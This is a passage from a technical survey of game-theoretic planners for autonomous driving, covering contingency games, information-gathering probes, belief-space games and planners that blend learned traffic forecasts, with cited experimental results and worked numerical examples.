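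In this example, the branching time affects the first move only because of the 1-metre limit. Without the limit, the first move would be +0.32 for every branching time from 2 to 10. As in MPOGames, quadratic costs with equal curvature make the best first move the belief-weighted average of the separate plans' first moves, $0.9\times0.4 - 0.1\times0.4$.

A branching time that is too early assumes the other driver's intention will become clear sooner than it does. Suppose the driver reveals nothing for five steps, but the ego vehicle plans at every step as if the intention will be clear after the next one. It gains 0.32 metres in each of the first four steps, then has to lose 0.28 metres in the fifth to keep the other target within reach. Its expected cost is 1.30, compared with 1.16 for a planner given the correct branching time. The ride is less smooth, but the ego vehicle can still reach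 either target.

### Estimating when an intention will show

A car doesn't know the branching time in advance. Peters and colleagues estimate it from the previous plan, which contains a predicted trajectory for each intention. For each intention in turn, the planner feeds the predicted positions into its belief update as if it had observed them, and finds the first step at which it would be nearly certain. The branching time is the latest of these steps:

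$$t_b = \max_\theta\ \min\left\{k \ge 2 : H\!\left(b_{\theta,k}\right) \le \tfrac14\right\}.$$

Here $b_{\theta,k}$ is the belief after $k$ predicted states under intention $\theta$, and $H$ is its entropy, scaled to equal 1 when the belief is split evenly between intentions. With two intentions, the threshold of ¼ corresponds to being about 96 percent sure. Zheng and colleagues give a similar figure, 95 percent, as an example of when a planner might treat another car's cut-in as decided. They argue that a planner that is less sure should prepare for both outcomes, whichever is more likely.

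The estimate depends on how far apart the predictions are and how precisely people follow them. Suppose two predicted paths move 10 centimetres further apart at each step. If people typically stray 10 centimetres from their predicted positions, a belief that starts evenly split between the paths passes the threshold after three steps. If they stray 40 centimetres, it takes seven. The car's plan therefore branches later around an erratic pedestrian.

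This calculation takes little compute because it assumes that the other agent follows a prediction exactly and never replans. It also keeps the branching time fixed while the solver optimizes the trajectory, so it doesn't account for the benefit of moves that would make the other agent's intention clear sooner.

### The jaywalking and overtaking tests

Peters and colleagues first evaluated individual plans for the jaywalking scene without executing them. They placed the pedestrian at 70 different starting positions and computed plans for branching times from 1 to 25. Branching at step 5 gave a lower average cost than never branching. The advantage was largest when the pedestrian started near the middle of the road, because whichever way the pedestrian went, the car's path would be clear by the time it arrived.

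They then simulated six seconds of driving, with the ego vehicle planning five seconds ahead and replanning every 0.2 seconds. Besides the jaywalking scene, they tested an overtaking scene in which a human-driven car behind slow traffic might change lanes or stay in its lane. They used 70 starting states for each of the other road users and five noise levels in the model of human behaviour. The ego vehicle always began by treating the possible intentions as equally likely.

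Planners in the simulated driving tests

| Planner | Assumption about the other agent's intention |
|---|---|
| Predictive control without a game | None: the other agent keeps its present velocity |
| Certainty-equivalent game | The likeliest intention is true |
| Fixed-belief game | The intention never becomes clear |
| Contingency game, $t_b = 2$ | The intention becomes clear after one step |
| Contingency game, estimated $t_b$ | The intention becomes clear when the heuristic predicts |
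| Contingency game, oracle $t_b$ | The planner knows from hindsight when it will become clear |

The four planners that prepared for several intentions failed in fewer than 1 percent of runs at every noise level, while the certainty-equivalent game and the predictive controller failed far more often. The contingency game with an estimated branching time had lower costs than both the fixed-belief game and the version that always branched after one step. The oracle had lower costs still, so a better estimate of the branching time would help.

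Individual runs show where the differences come from. For each scene, Peters and colleagues picked a run in which early observations favoured the wrong intention. The certainty-equivalent planner committed to that intention and collided. The fixed-belief planner braked hard and accelerated only when the uncertainty had gone. The contingency planner avoided the collision and most of the braking.

The failure rates are good evidence for preparing for more than one intention, but we can learn little from them about the value of game theory, since a game-based planner was among those that failed often. The predictive controller used a single crude forecast, and the comparison did not include a planner that branches over several forecasts without a game. The simulated people's behavior also came from solutions of the game itself, and the planner's list of possible intentions always included their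 true one. Peters and colleagues chose the entropy threshold because it performed best in a sweep of values, which may make the heuristic look slightly better than it is.

### One-step branching and MPOGames

Branching after one step assumes that intentions become clear by then, and MPOGames makes the same assumption by using QMDP. The higher cost of the one-step version suggests that MPOGames might also drive more efficiently if it planned for uncertainty to last longer, especially since its steps are only a quarter as long as those in the contingency tests.

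This remains a conjecture, because Peters and colleagues did not test MPOGames. Their scenes had hard constraints on where the ego vehicle could pass, and in the merge example above, the first move depended on the branching time only because of such a constraint. With the quadratic costs that MPOGames uses, a longer shared opening would not change its first control if the curvatures were the same in every mode. To benefit from a longer opening, MPOGames would have to account for collision costs or constraints more accurately. One-step branching was also no less safe by the measure used in these tests, as its failure rate stayed below 1 percent.

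Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2025), in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, tested one-step branching on merges. Their planner first lists manoeuvres for the ego vehicle, such as entering a particular gap or moving partway towards the lane to probe the other driver's reaction. The car it would have to negotiate with can assert itself or yield. The planner simulates each combination of manoeuvre and response, puts the costs in a table and looks for equilibria, including leader–follower ones. A second stage refines the trajectory as a tree with one branch for each equilibrium. As in MPOGames, the uncertainty is about which equilibrium the other driver will follow.

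Zhang and colleagues started 100 four-second simulations from recorded merges in the INTERACTION dataset. When the surrounding cars replayed their recorded motion, the branching planner and a planner that followed a single Nash equilibrium had no collisions, while the other four planners, including iLQGames, all had some. Compared with the single-equilibrium planner, the branching planner left more time to a potential collision in most scenarios and steered more smoothly, but it moved into the target lane slightly more slowly.

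In one of these merges, the car behind the gap slowed down for a second and then sped up. The branching planner returned to its own lane with more room than the single-equilibrium planner. Replayed cars cannot respond to the ego vehicle, which makes this test less realistic and, in one respect, harsher than real traffic. When Zhang and colleagues let the surrounding cars react according to a car-following formula, collision rates fell sharply.

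The first stage took about 10.5 milliseconds and the tree 1.1 milliseconds on average. The tree is quick to compute because the second stage treats the other cars' trajectories in each branch as fixed.

### Intentions that become clear at different times

A single branching time works well when only one road user's intentions are uncertain. With two such users, the ego vehicle must either follow the shared first part of the plan until both users' intentions are clear or commit to a branch while still unsure about one of them. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, September 2026) removed this restriction by letting the plan branch several times.

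Suppose two pedestrians are crossing one behind the other, and each may go left or right. This gives four joint intentions, each with its own plan. All four plans share their controls until the nearer pedestrian's intention is clear. They then split into two pairs, one for each direction that pedestrian may take, and the plans within a pair share controls until the farther pedestrian's intention is clear too. The planner estimates a branching time for each split using the entropy heuristic of Peters and colleagues. It must fix in advance which pedestrian's intention will become clear first.

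Lechardoy and colleagues use a form of ADMM to split the problem into a separate game for each joint intention. The solver solves these games in parallel. It then averages the controls that the plans in each group are supposed to share, penalises departures from the average and solves the games again. In the tests, the planner had eight such rounds at each step.

In 100 pairs of simulations, two people crossed the ego vehicle's path, the farther one moving after a delay. The ego vehicle passed both people safely in 66 runs when its plan had one branching time and in 94 when it had several. In the 62 pairs where both versions succeeded, the plans with several branching times reduced costs by 15 percent and the variation between successive controls by 26 percent.

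By these counts, the single-branch planner succeeded in four of the six runs in which the multi-branch planner failed, but the paper reports that the single-branch planner also failed in most of those runs. Either way, the multi-branch planner has a clear advantage, since it succeeded in 32 runs that the other did not complete. In some of its failures, the multi-branch planner stopped close to the point of conflict and found no way forward. In others, the solver had not converged and the ego vehicle came too close to a person. Both planners had the same limit of eight rounds, so unfinished calculations may also explain part of the single-branch planner's poor record.

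Mean planning time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per step. That is still more than twice the 0.2 seconds each step lasts, so the planner is too slow for real traffic, although a simulation can be paused while it runs. The measurements used eight processor cores and excluded the initial setup.

The number of joint intentions also grows exponentially with the number of uncertain vehicles, so four vehicles with two possible intentions each have 16 combinations. In an overtaking demonstration of this size, the median planning time was 2.14 seconds per step. The multi-branch planner completed the manoeuvre safely in 58 steps, which took under 12 seconds of driving but roughly two minutes of computation. The single-branch planner did not finish it in the time allowed. This was one scenario, with branching times set by hand.

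### Faster solvers

Other methods solve smaller contingency games much faster. Huang and colleagues showed that if agents are penalized equally for being close to each other, a contingency game is also a potential game, so their parallel solver can be used. They tested it on a two-vehicle overtaking scene in which the ego vehicle was unsure of the other car's target lane and speed. With 2 intentions, their solver took 0.006 seconds, compared with 0.275 seconds for the original contingency-game solver. With 10 intentions, the times were 0.059 and 22.8 seconds.

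The two solvers handled slightly different problems. The original forces the shared controls to be identical, while Huang and colleagues penalise differences between the branches' early states. They also penalise getting too close to the other car instead of forbidding it. If the penalties are too weak, the branches may begin slightly differently or pass too close to the other car. The plans still looked similar at every belief Huang and colleagues compared, and a planning time of 0.059 seconds fits within a 0.2-second step. Neither this solver nor the multi-branch one has been tested on the other's scenes.

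*Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) adds an upper layer for longer-term rules, such as "always return to the right-hand lane eventually". The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or next. Given the current situation, this layer determines which moves the other agents could make, which goal the ego vehicle should pursue in response to each, and which moves the rules forbid. A contingency game then plans the motion, with one branch for each combination of the other agents' possible moves.

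Their solver also replaces constraints with penalties. For a crosswalk scene with one car and one pedestrian, it took 1 to 8 milliseconds on average, depending on the length of the plan. In a three-car merge planned 30 steps ahead, it took 39 milliseconds, compared with 410 and 980 milliseconds for two established solvers. The trajectories differed slightly from the reference solutions.

Schweppe and Schmuck ran the planner 20 times a second on a small wheeled robot that had to enter an area without sharing it with another robot. Without the contingency game, the robot drove straight in and was still there when the other robot arrived. With the game, it anticipated the other robot's arrival, stayed out, and entered soon after the other had left. In a highway simulation, a fast car moved into the lane that the ego vehicle wanted to use for overtaking. A conventional predictive controller with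 a short horizon pulled out in front of the fast car, while the contingency planner, with the same horizon, waited for it to pass. The ego vehicle recognised the fast car's intention only after the car had begun to change lanes, so the benefit came from responding correctly to a visible manoeuvre rather than predicting it.

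## Planners that act to find out what the other driver intends

A contingency planner estimates when the other driver's intention will become clear, but it doesn't act to find out sooner. A driver on a ramp can find out sooner by edging towards the lane and watching how the other driver responds. Control theorists call this *dual control*, because the same action moves the vehicle and affects what the driver learns. The term dates from Alexander Feldbaum's work in 1960.

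### What edging forward is worth

In the earlier merge example, edging over revealed the other driver's intention with certainty, and holding speed revealed nothing. In practice, the other driver's response to either move is only partly informative. The ego vehicle again assigns probability 0.6 to the other driver yielding. A moment later, it must either go, if that probability has risen above 0.75, or yield.

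Illustration: two ways to spend the last moment before deciding (invented numbers)

| | Hold speed | Edge over |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the move itself | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a driver who means to yield lifts off | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a driver who means to go lifts off | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Belief in yielding after a lift | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Belief in yielding after no lift | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Expected cost of the final decision | 2.2 | 0.94 |
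| Total | 2.5 | 1.44 |

Holding speed provides some evidence, but even a lift leaves the belief below 0.75. The ego vehicle yields whatever it sees, so the evidence is worth nothing. After edging over, it goes if the other driver lifts off and yields otherwise. Write $V(b)$ for the lowest expected cost of deciding with belief $b$, and $b_o$ for the belief after an observation $o$. The *value of information* is then

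$$V(b) - \mathbb{E}_o\left[V(b_o)\right],$$

which for edging over is $2.2 - 0.94 = 1.26$. Edging over pays if it costs less than 1.26 more than holding speed. Here it costs only 0.2 more, and at that price it pays for any belief between 0.31 and 0.94. MPOGames would still hold speed, because it expects certainty at the next step either way.

With a collision penalty of 100 instead of 10, the ego vehicle should go only if its belief is above 0.97. One lift no longer raises the belief that far, so edging over once has no benefit. A second lift of the same kind would raise it to 0.99, so a planner has to look at least two replies ahead to find the benefit of edging over.

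### A reward for learning

One way to make a planner probe is to pay it for reducing its uncertainty. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, did this for a car that does not know whether a human driver is attentive or distracted. At each step the car's reward is

$$H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the belief and $r_{\text{goal}}$ covers ordinary driving, including collision avoidance. Over a whole plan, all the entropy terms except the first and last cancel, so the car is paid for how little uncertainty remains at the end. The team set the weight $\lambda$ by experiment.

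For each type of driver, the planner computes that driver's best response to the ego vehicle's whole plan and how the response would change with the plan. It therefore keeps the influence term that iterative best response sets to zero. It also assumes the driver knows the plan in advance, an assumption that led to a collision in Fisac and colleagues' merge test.

The optimiser produced three probes: nudging into the neighbouring lane, braking in front of a following car and inching into an intersection. Sadigh and colleagues tested them on eight people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants either watched the road or played a game on a phone. The car estimated whether a driver was attentive more accurately when it probed than when it only observed, for both attentive and distracted drivers. Averaged over probing and observing, the estimated probability of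 being attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The differences were highly statistically significant, but eight people aged 21 to 26 are a narrow sample. Planning ran close to real time.

A reward for learning can also encourage a planner to gather information that won't change its decision. In the merge example, suppose the planner's belief that the other driver will yield is 0.2. Edging over would roughly halve the expected entropy, from 0.72 to 0.36 bits. But even if the other driver lifted off the accelerator, the belief would rise only to 0.69, and the ego vehicle would still yield. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports better results from probing than from passive learning in simulated driving, and suggests replacing its hand-designed probing objective with a learned one.

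### Probing only when it pays

Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, dispense with the bonus. Their planner approximates the full decision problem,

$$V_t(x,b) = \min_{u^1}\ \left\{ l^1(x,u^1) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(x',b')\right] \right\}.$$

The next belief $b'$ depends on the ego vehicle's control, so a probe lowers the expected future cost exactly when the knowledge is useful.

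The planner represents the future as a *scenario tree*. It samples a few combinations of intention and noise, creates a branch for each, updates its belief about the other driver's intention within each branch, and samples again. After a few steps it stops branching and extends each branch without updating the belief further. When the optimiser adjusts the ego vehicle's controls, the predicted positions, beliefs and branch probabilities also change.

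In simulated tests, the ego vehicle tried either to overtake a driver who might be distracted and might prefer either lane, or to cross an intersection with a driver who might not cooperate. Hu and Fisac ran 100 trials for each setting of each planner. Their planner's collision rate stayed below 15 percent even at its least cautious setting. In the overtaking tests, a version with the information bonus of Sadigh and colleagues also had few collisions but scored consistently worse on the driving objective. In one trial, Hu and Fisac's planner overtook in 6 seconds, whereas the particle-filter planner of Peters and colleagues was still behind the human after 10 seconds because it never inferred that the human would make room.

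Average planning time per step, in seconds

| Planner | One human | Three humans |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tree with probing | 0.478 | 4.03 |
| Scenario tree with information bonus | 0.481 | 4.17 |
| Scenario tree without probing | 0.184 | 1.37 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 0.333 | 0.775 |
| Particle filter of Peters and colleagues | 1.92 | 19.3 |

Each step lasted 0.2 seconds, but the probing planner took more than twice that long with one human and about twenty times that long with three. The simulated humans were also generated by the same kind of game solver that the planner used to predict them, which makes their responses easier to interpret than those of real drivers. *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans’ Latent States* (2021) reports real-time planning with probing. Its planner combines a tree search with open-loop strategies, which are faster but cannot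 probe by themselves.

*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) applies dual control to a ramp merge. In one simulated episode, the ego vehicle starts with a neutral belief about whether the other driver is cautious or aggressive. After 0.8 seconds it accelerates, the other driver yields, and the belief converges to "cautious". This inference is sound if caution is a fixed trait, but an undecided driver may yield because the ego vehicle accelerated. In that case, the acceleration determines the merging order instead of revealing it, and the ego vehicle may overestimate how much that driver will cooperate later.

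### Games with Gaussian beliefs

In *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (2019), Wilko Schwarting and colleagues bring information gathering into a game much like the one that iLQGames solves. The belief is a bell curve over the physical state, and its mean and covariance become part of the state of the game. The solver predicts how future measurements will narrow the curve. For a single quantity with variance $\sigma^2$ and a sensor error with variance $r^2$, one measurement leaves a variance of

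$$\frac{\sigma^2 r^2}{\sigma^2 + r^2}.$$

If the sensor error depends on where the ego vehicle is, its movements affect how much information it gets. Suppose its estimate of the other car's position is accurate to within 2 metres. A measurement from behind a parked van, where the sensor error is also 2 metres, reduces this uncertainty to 1.4 metres. A measurement from slightly further forward, where the sensor error is 1 metre, reduces it to 0.9 metres. The backward pass uses quadratic approximations in both the belief and the cars' motion, so the resulting policy balances the penalty for moving forward against the better view.

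Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on surveillance, guiding a blind agent, and racing. Agents using it won 44 percent more races than a baseline without game theory and 34 percent more than one without belief-space planning. Computing time grows in proportion to the length of the plan, but much faster with the number of agents. With four state variables per car, the belief for two cars has 8 means and 36 distinct covariance entries, or 44 numbers in total. For four cars it has 16 and 136, or 152 in total. If the work grows with the cube of that total, doubling the number of cars from two to four multiplies it by about 40. Vakil, Coffey and Pierson (2024) reduce the work in *Partial Belief Space Planning for Scaling Stochastic Dynamic Games* by carrying only part of the belief forward.

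A Gaussian belief, like the Gaussian policies of Mehr and colleagues, cannot represent a choice between going and yielding, so for a merge the planner would need one Gaussian for going and another for yielding.

### When every driver is uncertain

The other driver is usually trying to work out the ego vehicle's intentions too. A *partially observable stochastic game* (POSG) models this by giving each agent private observations and having it choose actions based on what it has seen and done so far. If the ego vehicle edges over, the other driver has to judge whether it is committed or only testing. A driver who suspects a test may hold speed to discourage it, so an ego vehicle that anticipates this should not take held speed as proof that the driver will not yield. Each agent therefore needs beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. MMELQGames and MPOGames both make assumptions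 that avoid this regress.

*Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (Becker and Sunberg, 2024) explains why methods for a single uncertain agent do not carry over to games. An agent in a POMDP can compute its belief from its own history, but in a game that belief also depends on the other agents' policies, which the solver has yet to find. A solver can work with complete histories instead, but the number of possible policies then grows very quickly. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent has 128 deterministic policies if it makes three decisions and more than two billion if it makes five.

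Mel Krusniak, Hang Xu and colleagues present an approximate solver in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*. Each agent keeps a set of 1,000 particles, and each particle contains possible positions for all the agents and what they have observed. In principle every agent has the same set, so no agent needs a separate model of the others' beliefs. A small neural network for each agent turns recent observations into an action, and the solver trains all the networks together by gradient descent. As in Hu and Fisac's planner, information has value only through its effect on the agent's ordinary costs.

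In simulated games of tag between two drones with limited fields of view, planning for future observations cut the pursuer's average cost, measured in distance, from 12.58 to 9.97 against an evader that did not plan for them. In a warehouse, a robot that was unsure where another robot was first drove to a station with accurate position readings, then chose the task further from the other robot. In a hide-and-seek game, however, the evader did slightly worse when it planned for future observations. Krusniak and colleagues suggest that six past observations were too few for that game. These comparisons assumed that both players found the same equilibrium. One gradient step took between 0.06 and 0.22 seconds per agent, and a plan used 100 steps, so planning took 6 to 22 seconds per agent.

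Becker and Sunberg build a tree in which each node stands for one joint history and holds particles for the possible states. For each agent, they group the nodes that the agent cannot tell apart, and its policy must treat all nodes in a group the same way. The solver can postpone assigning probabilities within a group until it knows the other agents' policies. It finds the policies by repeatedly shifting probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. Becker and Sunberg prove error bounds that do not depend directly on the number of physical states, although they call the bounds extremely loose.

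The test was also a game of tag, with five moves and six directions to choose from, in which players could see only which quadrant the opponent was in. The policies were highly random, which makes them hard for the opponent to predict. A POMDP planner has no reason to randomise, because a POMDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. The equilibrium solver works only for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both drivers lose from a crash in a merge, so merging would need a different solver, though the tree and the main error bound would still apply. The method also does not replan during the game, and its computation still grows exponentially with plan length.

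### The risk to other drivers

A planner that probes experiments on people who have not agreed to take part. In the merge example, the risk falls mainly on drivers who mean to go. If the ego vehicle holds its speed and then yields, these drivers have a cost of 0. If it edges over, their average cost is 1, because one in ten of them lifts off the accelerator anyway, the ego vehicle goes and the cars collide. For drivers who mean to yield, probing lowers the average cost from 3 to 1.2 because the two cars stop waiting for each other. The average over both groups falls from 1.8 to 1.12, so probing can help other drivers on average while endangering some who would have been safe without it.

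Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged that people might dislike being probed, and that a defensive driver might become aggressive in response. To address safety, they kept collision avoidance in the car's reward. In the simulator, the car returned to its lane, braked less or backed up when the driver was distracted. But it had to start probing to detect the distraction, and distracted drivers are the least able to react to a probe. Hu and Fisac can answer that their planner probes only as much as it needs to and has fewer collisions as a result. How much it needs to probe depends on the robot's own costs, although they suggest that the method could also account for other people's.

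Another approach is to add a separate safety system that can override the planner. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) uses a "shield" that replaces the plan with a fallback manoeuvre when danger is imminent, and its planner accounts for possible future overrides. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac tested it in simulations with recorded human trajectories from Waymo's dataset. Hu and Fisac list shielding as an option for their probing planner, but in their own tests they only penalised unsafe states.

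In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) limit the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average cost of the worst outcomes. If 18 of 20 simulated outcomes cost 1 and the other two cost 10 and 30, the overall average is 2.9, but the average of the worst tenth is 20. Limiting the second figure can rule out a probe that has a low average cost. In simulated merges and intersections, their planner succeeded more often and finished sooner than existing methods. They say the limit keeps probing within human risk tolerance, but the designer chooses the threshold in advance. The planner also applies the limit to a separate control for each mode and then executes the weighted average of those controls, which may not satisfy every mode's limit.

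*When to Probe and When to Act* adjusts such a limit to how clear the other driver's intention is, and shifts from probing to driving on as further information becomes less useful. Its analysis bounds how much seeking information can worsen the planner's objective, based on the remaining ambiguity and the solver's error. The bound does not settle how much risk other drivers should have to bear.

Researchers have largely not tested whether people would accept being probed. According to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), they mostly use simulations without human drivers to evaluate planners that model human responses, with measures such as the automated vehicle's speed, acceleration and safety margins.

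## Adding learned predictions of human driving to the game

The planners described so far require a designer to specify the other drivers' costs and list their possible intentions or merging orders, but real drivers may not match either. A neural network trained on recorded traffic needs no such list, but it usually forecasts each car separately. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Driving is a Game* that such a forecast averages over whatever the other cars, including the ego vehicle, might do.

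*Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (Lidard, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds the forecast into the game. In its planner, KLGame, drivers still respond to one another, but each driver's objective also penalizes behavior unlike that of the people in the data. Mehr and colleagues had used recorded merges only to set the weights in the drivers' objectives.

### A penalty for unusual driving

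KLGame replaces the entropy bonus of the maximum-entropy game with a penalty for departing from a *reference policy* $\tilde\pi^i$, which gives the forecast probability of each control in each state. Driver $i$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t l^i(x_t,u_t^1,u_t^2) + \lambda^i D_{KL}\big(\pi_t^i\,\|\,\tilde\pi_t^i\big)\right], \qquad D_{KL}(\pi\|\tilde\pi) = \int \pi(u)\log\frac{\pi(u)}{\tilde\pi(u)}\,du.$$

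Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the maximum-entropy proof, with the average taken over the driver's own policy. It grows without limit as the reference probability of controls the driver uses approaches zero. The weight $\lambda$ scales the penalty for departing from the reference.

The proof that led to the Gibbs policy needs only one change, and the best response becomes

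$$\pi^i(u\mid x) \propto \tilde\pi^i(u\mid x)\,e^{-\bar Q^i(x,u)/\lambda^i}.$$

A control is likely if people often choose it and its expected cost is low. The value of the state is $-\lambda\log\int e^{-\bar Q/\lambda}\,\tilde\pi\,du$. The KLGame paper leaves $\lambda$ out of the exponent, but Liu and colleagues give the correct formula in their extension of the method.

If the reference $\tilde\pi$ makes every control equally likely, $\log\tilde\pi$ is constant. The penalty is then $-\lambda H[\pi]$ plus a constant, which is equivalent to the entropy bonus with temperature $\lambda$. The maximum-entropy game is therefore KLGame with an uninformative reference.

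### The compromise in one dimension

Suppose a driver has one control. The cost-to-go is $\tfrac12 q(u-g)^2$, where $g$ is what a perfectly rational driver would do and $q$ is the curvature. The reference is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Multiplying the two exponentials adds their exponents, and completing the square gives another bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2$ and mean $\mu$:

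$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{q}{\lambda}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m/s^2 + qg/\lambda}{1/s^2 + q/\lambda}.$$

The driver's average control is a weighted average of the forecast and the game's solution $g$, each weighted by its *precision*, the inverse of its variance. As $s^2$ grows, the forecast's weight approaches zero and the driver's policy approaches the maximum-entropy policy, a bell curve with mean $g$ and variance $\lambda/q$. The driver chooses $g$ with certainty in the limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and the policy approaches the reference as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

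In a game, $g$ depends on what the other driver does. In the earlier one-step merge, the ego vehicle is 6 metres ahead and both drivers want a lead of 10. With rational drivers, the ego vehicle gains 1 metre and the other car drops back 2. Suppose recorded drivers in the other car's position usually hold their speed, so the other car's reference has mean 0 and variance 1/3. The ego vehicle has a flat reference.

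Illustration: the one-step merge with a forecast that the other car will hold its speed

| Weight $\lambda$ on the other driver's forecast | Ego vehicle gains (m) | Other car drops back (m) | Lead afterwards (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 8.40 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 0.13 | 8.06 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0 | 8.00 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the forecast and the game have equal weight for the other driver. If we averaged their separate answers, the other car would drop back 1 metre, but in the equilibrium it drops back only 0.8 metres because the ego vehicle expects less help and gains more distance itself.

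Lidard and colleagues prove that with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian references, one backward pass gives the exact equilibrium, as in iLQGames. For real vehicle dynamics, they repeat the iLQGames cycle and also approximate the reference at each step with a Gaussian centered on its peak.

### Several manoeuvres from one forecast

A forecast for a merge usually has several peaks, one for each plausible manoeuvre. KLGame treats the forecast as a mixture of bell curves and plans over a tree with a branch for each peak. The solver makes a separate approximation along every branch, so the resulting policy is also a mixture and can describe a driver who might go first or second. The user doesn't have to list the possible merging orders, but still chooses how many branches to keep. The tree also leaves out any manoeuvre that isn't in the forecast.

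The exact formula also changes the probability of each manoeuvre. Suppose the forecast gives equal probability to moves of $+1$ and $-1$ metre, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the game favours $-1$ and $\lambda/q$ is 1, the formula lowers the probability of the $+1$ manoeuvre from 50 to 17 percent. KLGame keeps it at 50 percent, so the game adjusts how a driver would carry out each manoeuvre, but the ego vehicle's plan does not make the driver any more or less likely to yield.

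In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig and colleagues instead keep the candidate trajectories fixed and change only their weights. A forecasting network proposes trajectories for the surrounding cars, and a rule-based generator proposes them for the ego vehicle. The method then takes each car in turn and multiplies the weight of each of its trajectories by $e^{cR}$, where the reward $R$ covers progress, comfort and distance from the other cars' weighted trajectories.

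The factor $c$ is a confidence between 0 and 1 for each surrounding driver. The planner raises it when the reweighted trajectories have fit that driver's recent motion better than the original forecast, and lowers it when the fit has been worse. Suppose the forecast gives yielding a probability of 0.3, but the ego vehicle's plan makes yielding 2 units of reward better for the other driver. One update raises the probability to 0.76 if $c = 1$, but only to 0.34 if $c = 0.1$. The planner improved on earlier ones by 11 percent in simulated lane changes.

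### Toll lanes, a racetrack and recorded traffic

The first KLGame experiment tested whether a reference can lead the solver out of a poor equilibrium. Two cars approach a tollbooth with two lanes. Both benefit from using different lanes, but the second car strongly prefers the lane that the first is in. Crossing between lanes is heavily penalized, so a solver that moves in small steps keeps the first car where it is. In 100 trials, iLQGames never separated the cars. The maximum-entropy game, which explored at random, separated them in 28 percent of trials, but in 32 percent a car left the road or the cars collided. KLGame separated them every time without an accident. The reference was a constant turn, set by hand as a stand-in for data, so the test shows that a good reference helps but not that recorded driving would supply one.

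For the second test, two expert racers drove in a simulator, and a neural network learned cost weights from their races. The resulting reference policy overtook aggressively. In simulated races on a copy of the Thunderhill track in California, the ego vehicle started behind a defensive rival and was solely responsible for avoiding contact. At $\lambda = 0$, it followed the fastest line and never passed. At $\lambda = 50$, it overtook safely. At $\lambda = 50{,}000$, it imitated the reference so closely that it crashed, although its own cost function penalised collisions.

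Lidard and colleagues then added a second mode, in which the ego vehicle follows the rival at a constant distance. The planner chose the overtaking mode only if its planned trajectory was free of collisions. With this change, the ego vehicle passed safely even at $\lambda = 50{,}000$.

Results of 100 simulated races with varied starting positions and rivals

| Planner | Races without an accident (%) | Races with a successful pass (%) |
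|---|---|---|
| Reference policy alone | 73 | 100 |
| Reference policy with collision check | 90 | 86 |
| KLGame, overtaking mode only | 85 | 96 |
| KLGame, both modes, with collision check | 95 | 92 |

Much of KLGame's safety comes from the collision check, which raised the reference policy's safety rate from 73 to 90 percent. When both planners used the check, KLGame had five more safe races and six more passes than the reference policy, but these differences are too small to rule out chance.

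The third test used recorded city traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The reference was Motion Transformer (MTR), a forecasting network, and the hand-written costs penalized only collisions, driving off the road, and control effort. Each planner drove the ego vehicle in 500 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions, while the other car followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

Simulated driving in 500 recorded scenes

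| Planner for the ego vehicle | Collision rate (%) | Average distance from the recorded path over 8 seconds (m) |
|---|---|---|
| iLQGames | 13 | 3.34 |
| Maximum-entropy game | 13 | 3.34 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 10 | 8.04 |
| MTR | 12 | 2.19 |
| KLGame | 9 | 2.45 |

iLQGames and the maximum-entropy game had identical results, as the theory predicts, because their average plans are the same. Both also tracked MTR's most likely trajectory, so KLGame's advantage over them comes from how it used the forecast. KLGame had 45 collisions to MTR's 60 and stayed almost as close to the recorded paths as MTR did. Chance could explain the difference in collisions, and could more easily explain the difference of about five between KLGame and the Intelligent Driver Model. No person reacted to the ego vehicle in any of these scenes.

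With around four cars, the planner ran ten times a second on a desktop computer. The computation per cycle grows with the number of branches, the cube of the number of cars and the cube of the number of state variables. Doubling the number of cars can multiply the computation by 64, because it can also double the number of state variables.

### Finding equilibria in recorded traffic

KLGame takes its modes from a forecasting network, which may produce only a few predictions, many of them nearly the same. *NashFormer* (Lidard, So and colleagues, 2023) uses game theory to train a network to predict a wider range of outcomes. The method first learns how likely each action is given the state of every car, assuming that recorded drivers play a maximum-entropy equilibrium, and uses these probabilities to score joint trajectories. Mean Shift clustering then moves each candidate trajectory towards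 better-scoring neighbours, and the peaks it reaches are treated as local equilibria. Training penalises the network when its predictions miss an equilibrium. At prediction time, a filter removes predictions that repeat an equilibrium until every equilibrium is covered.

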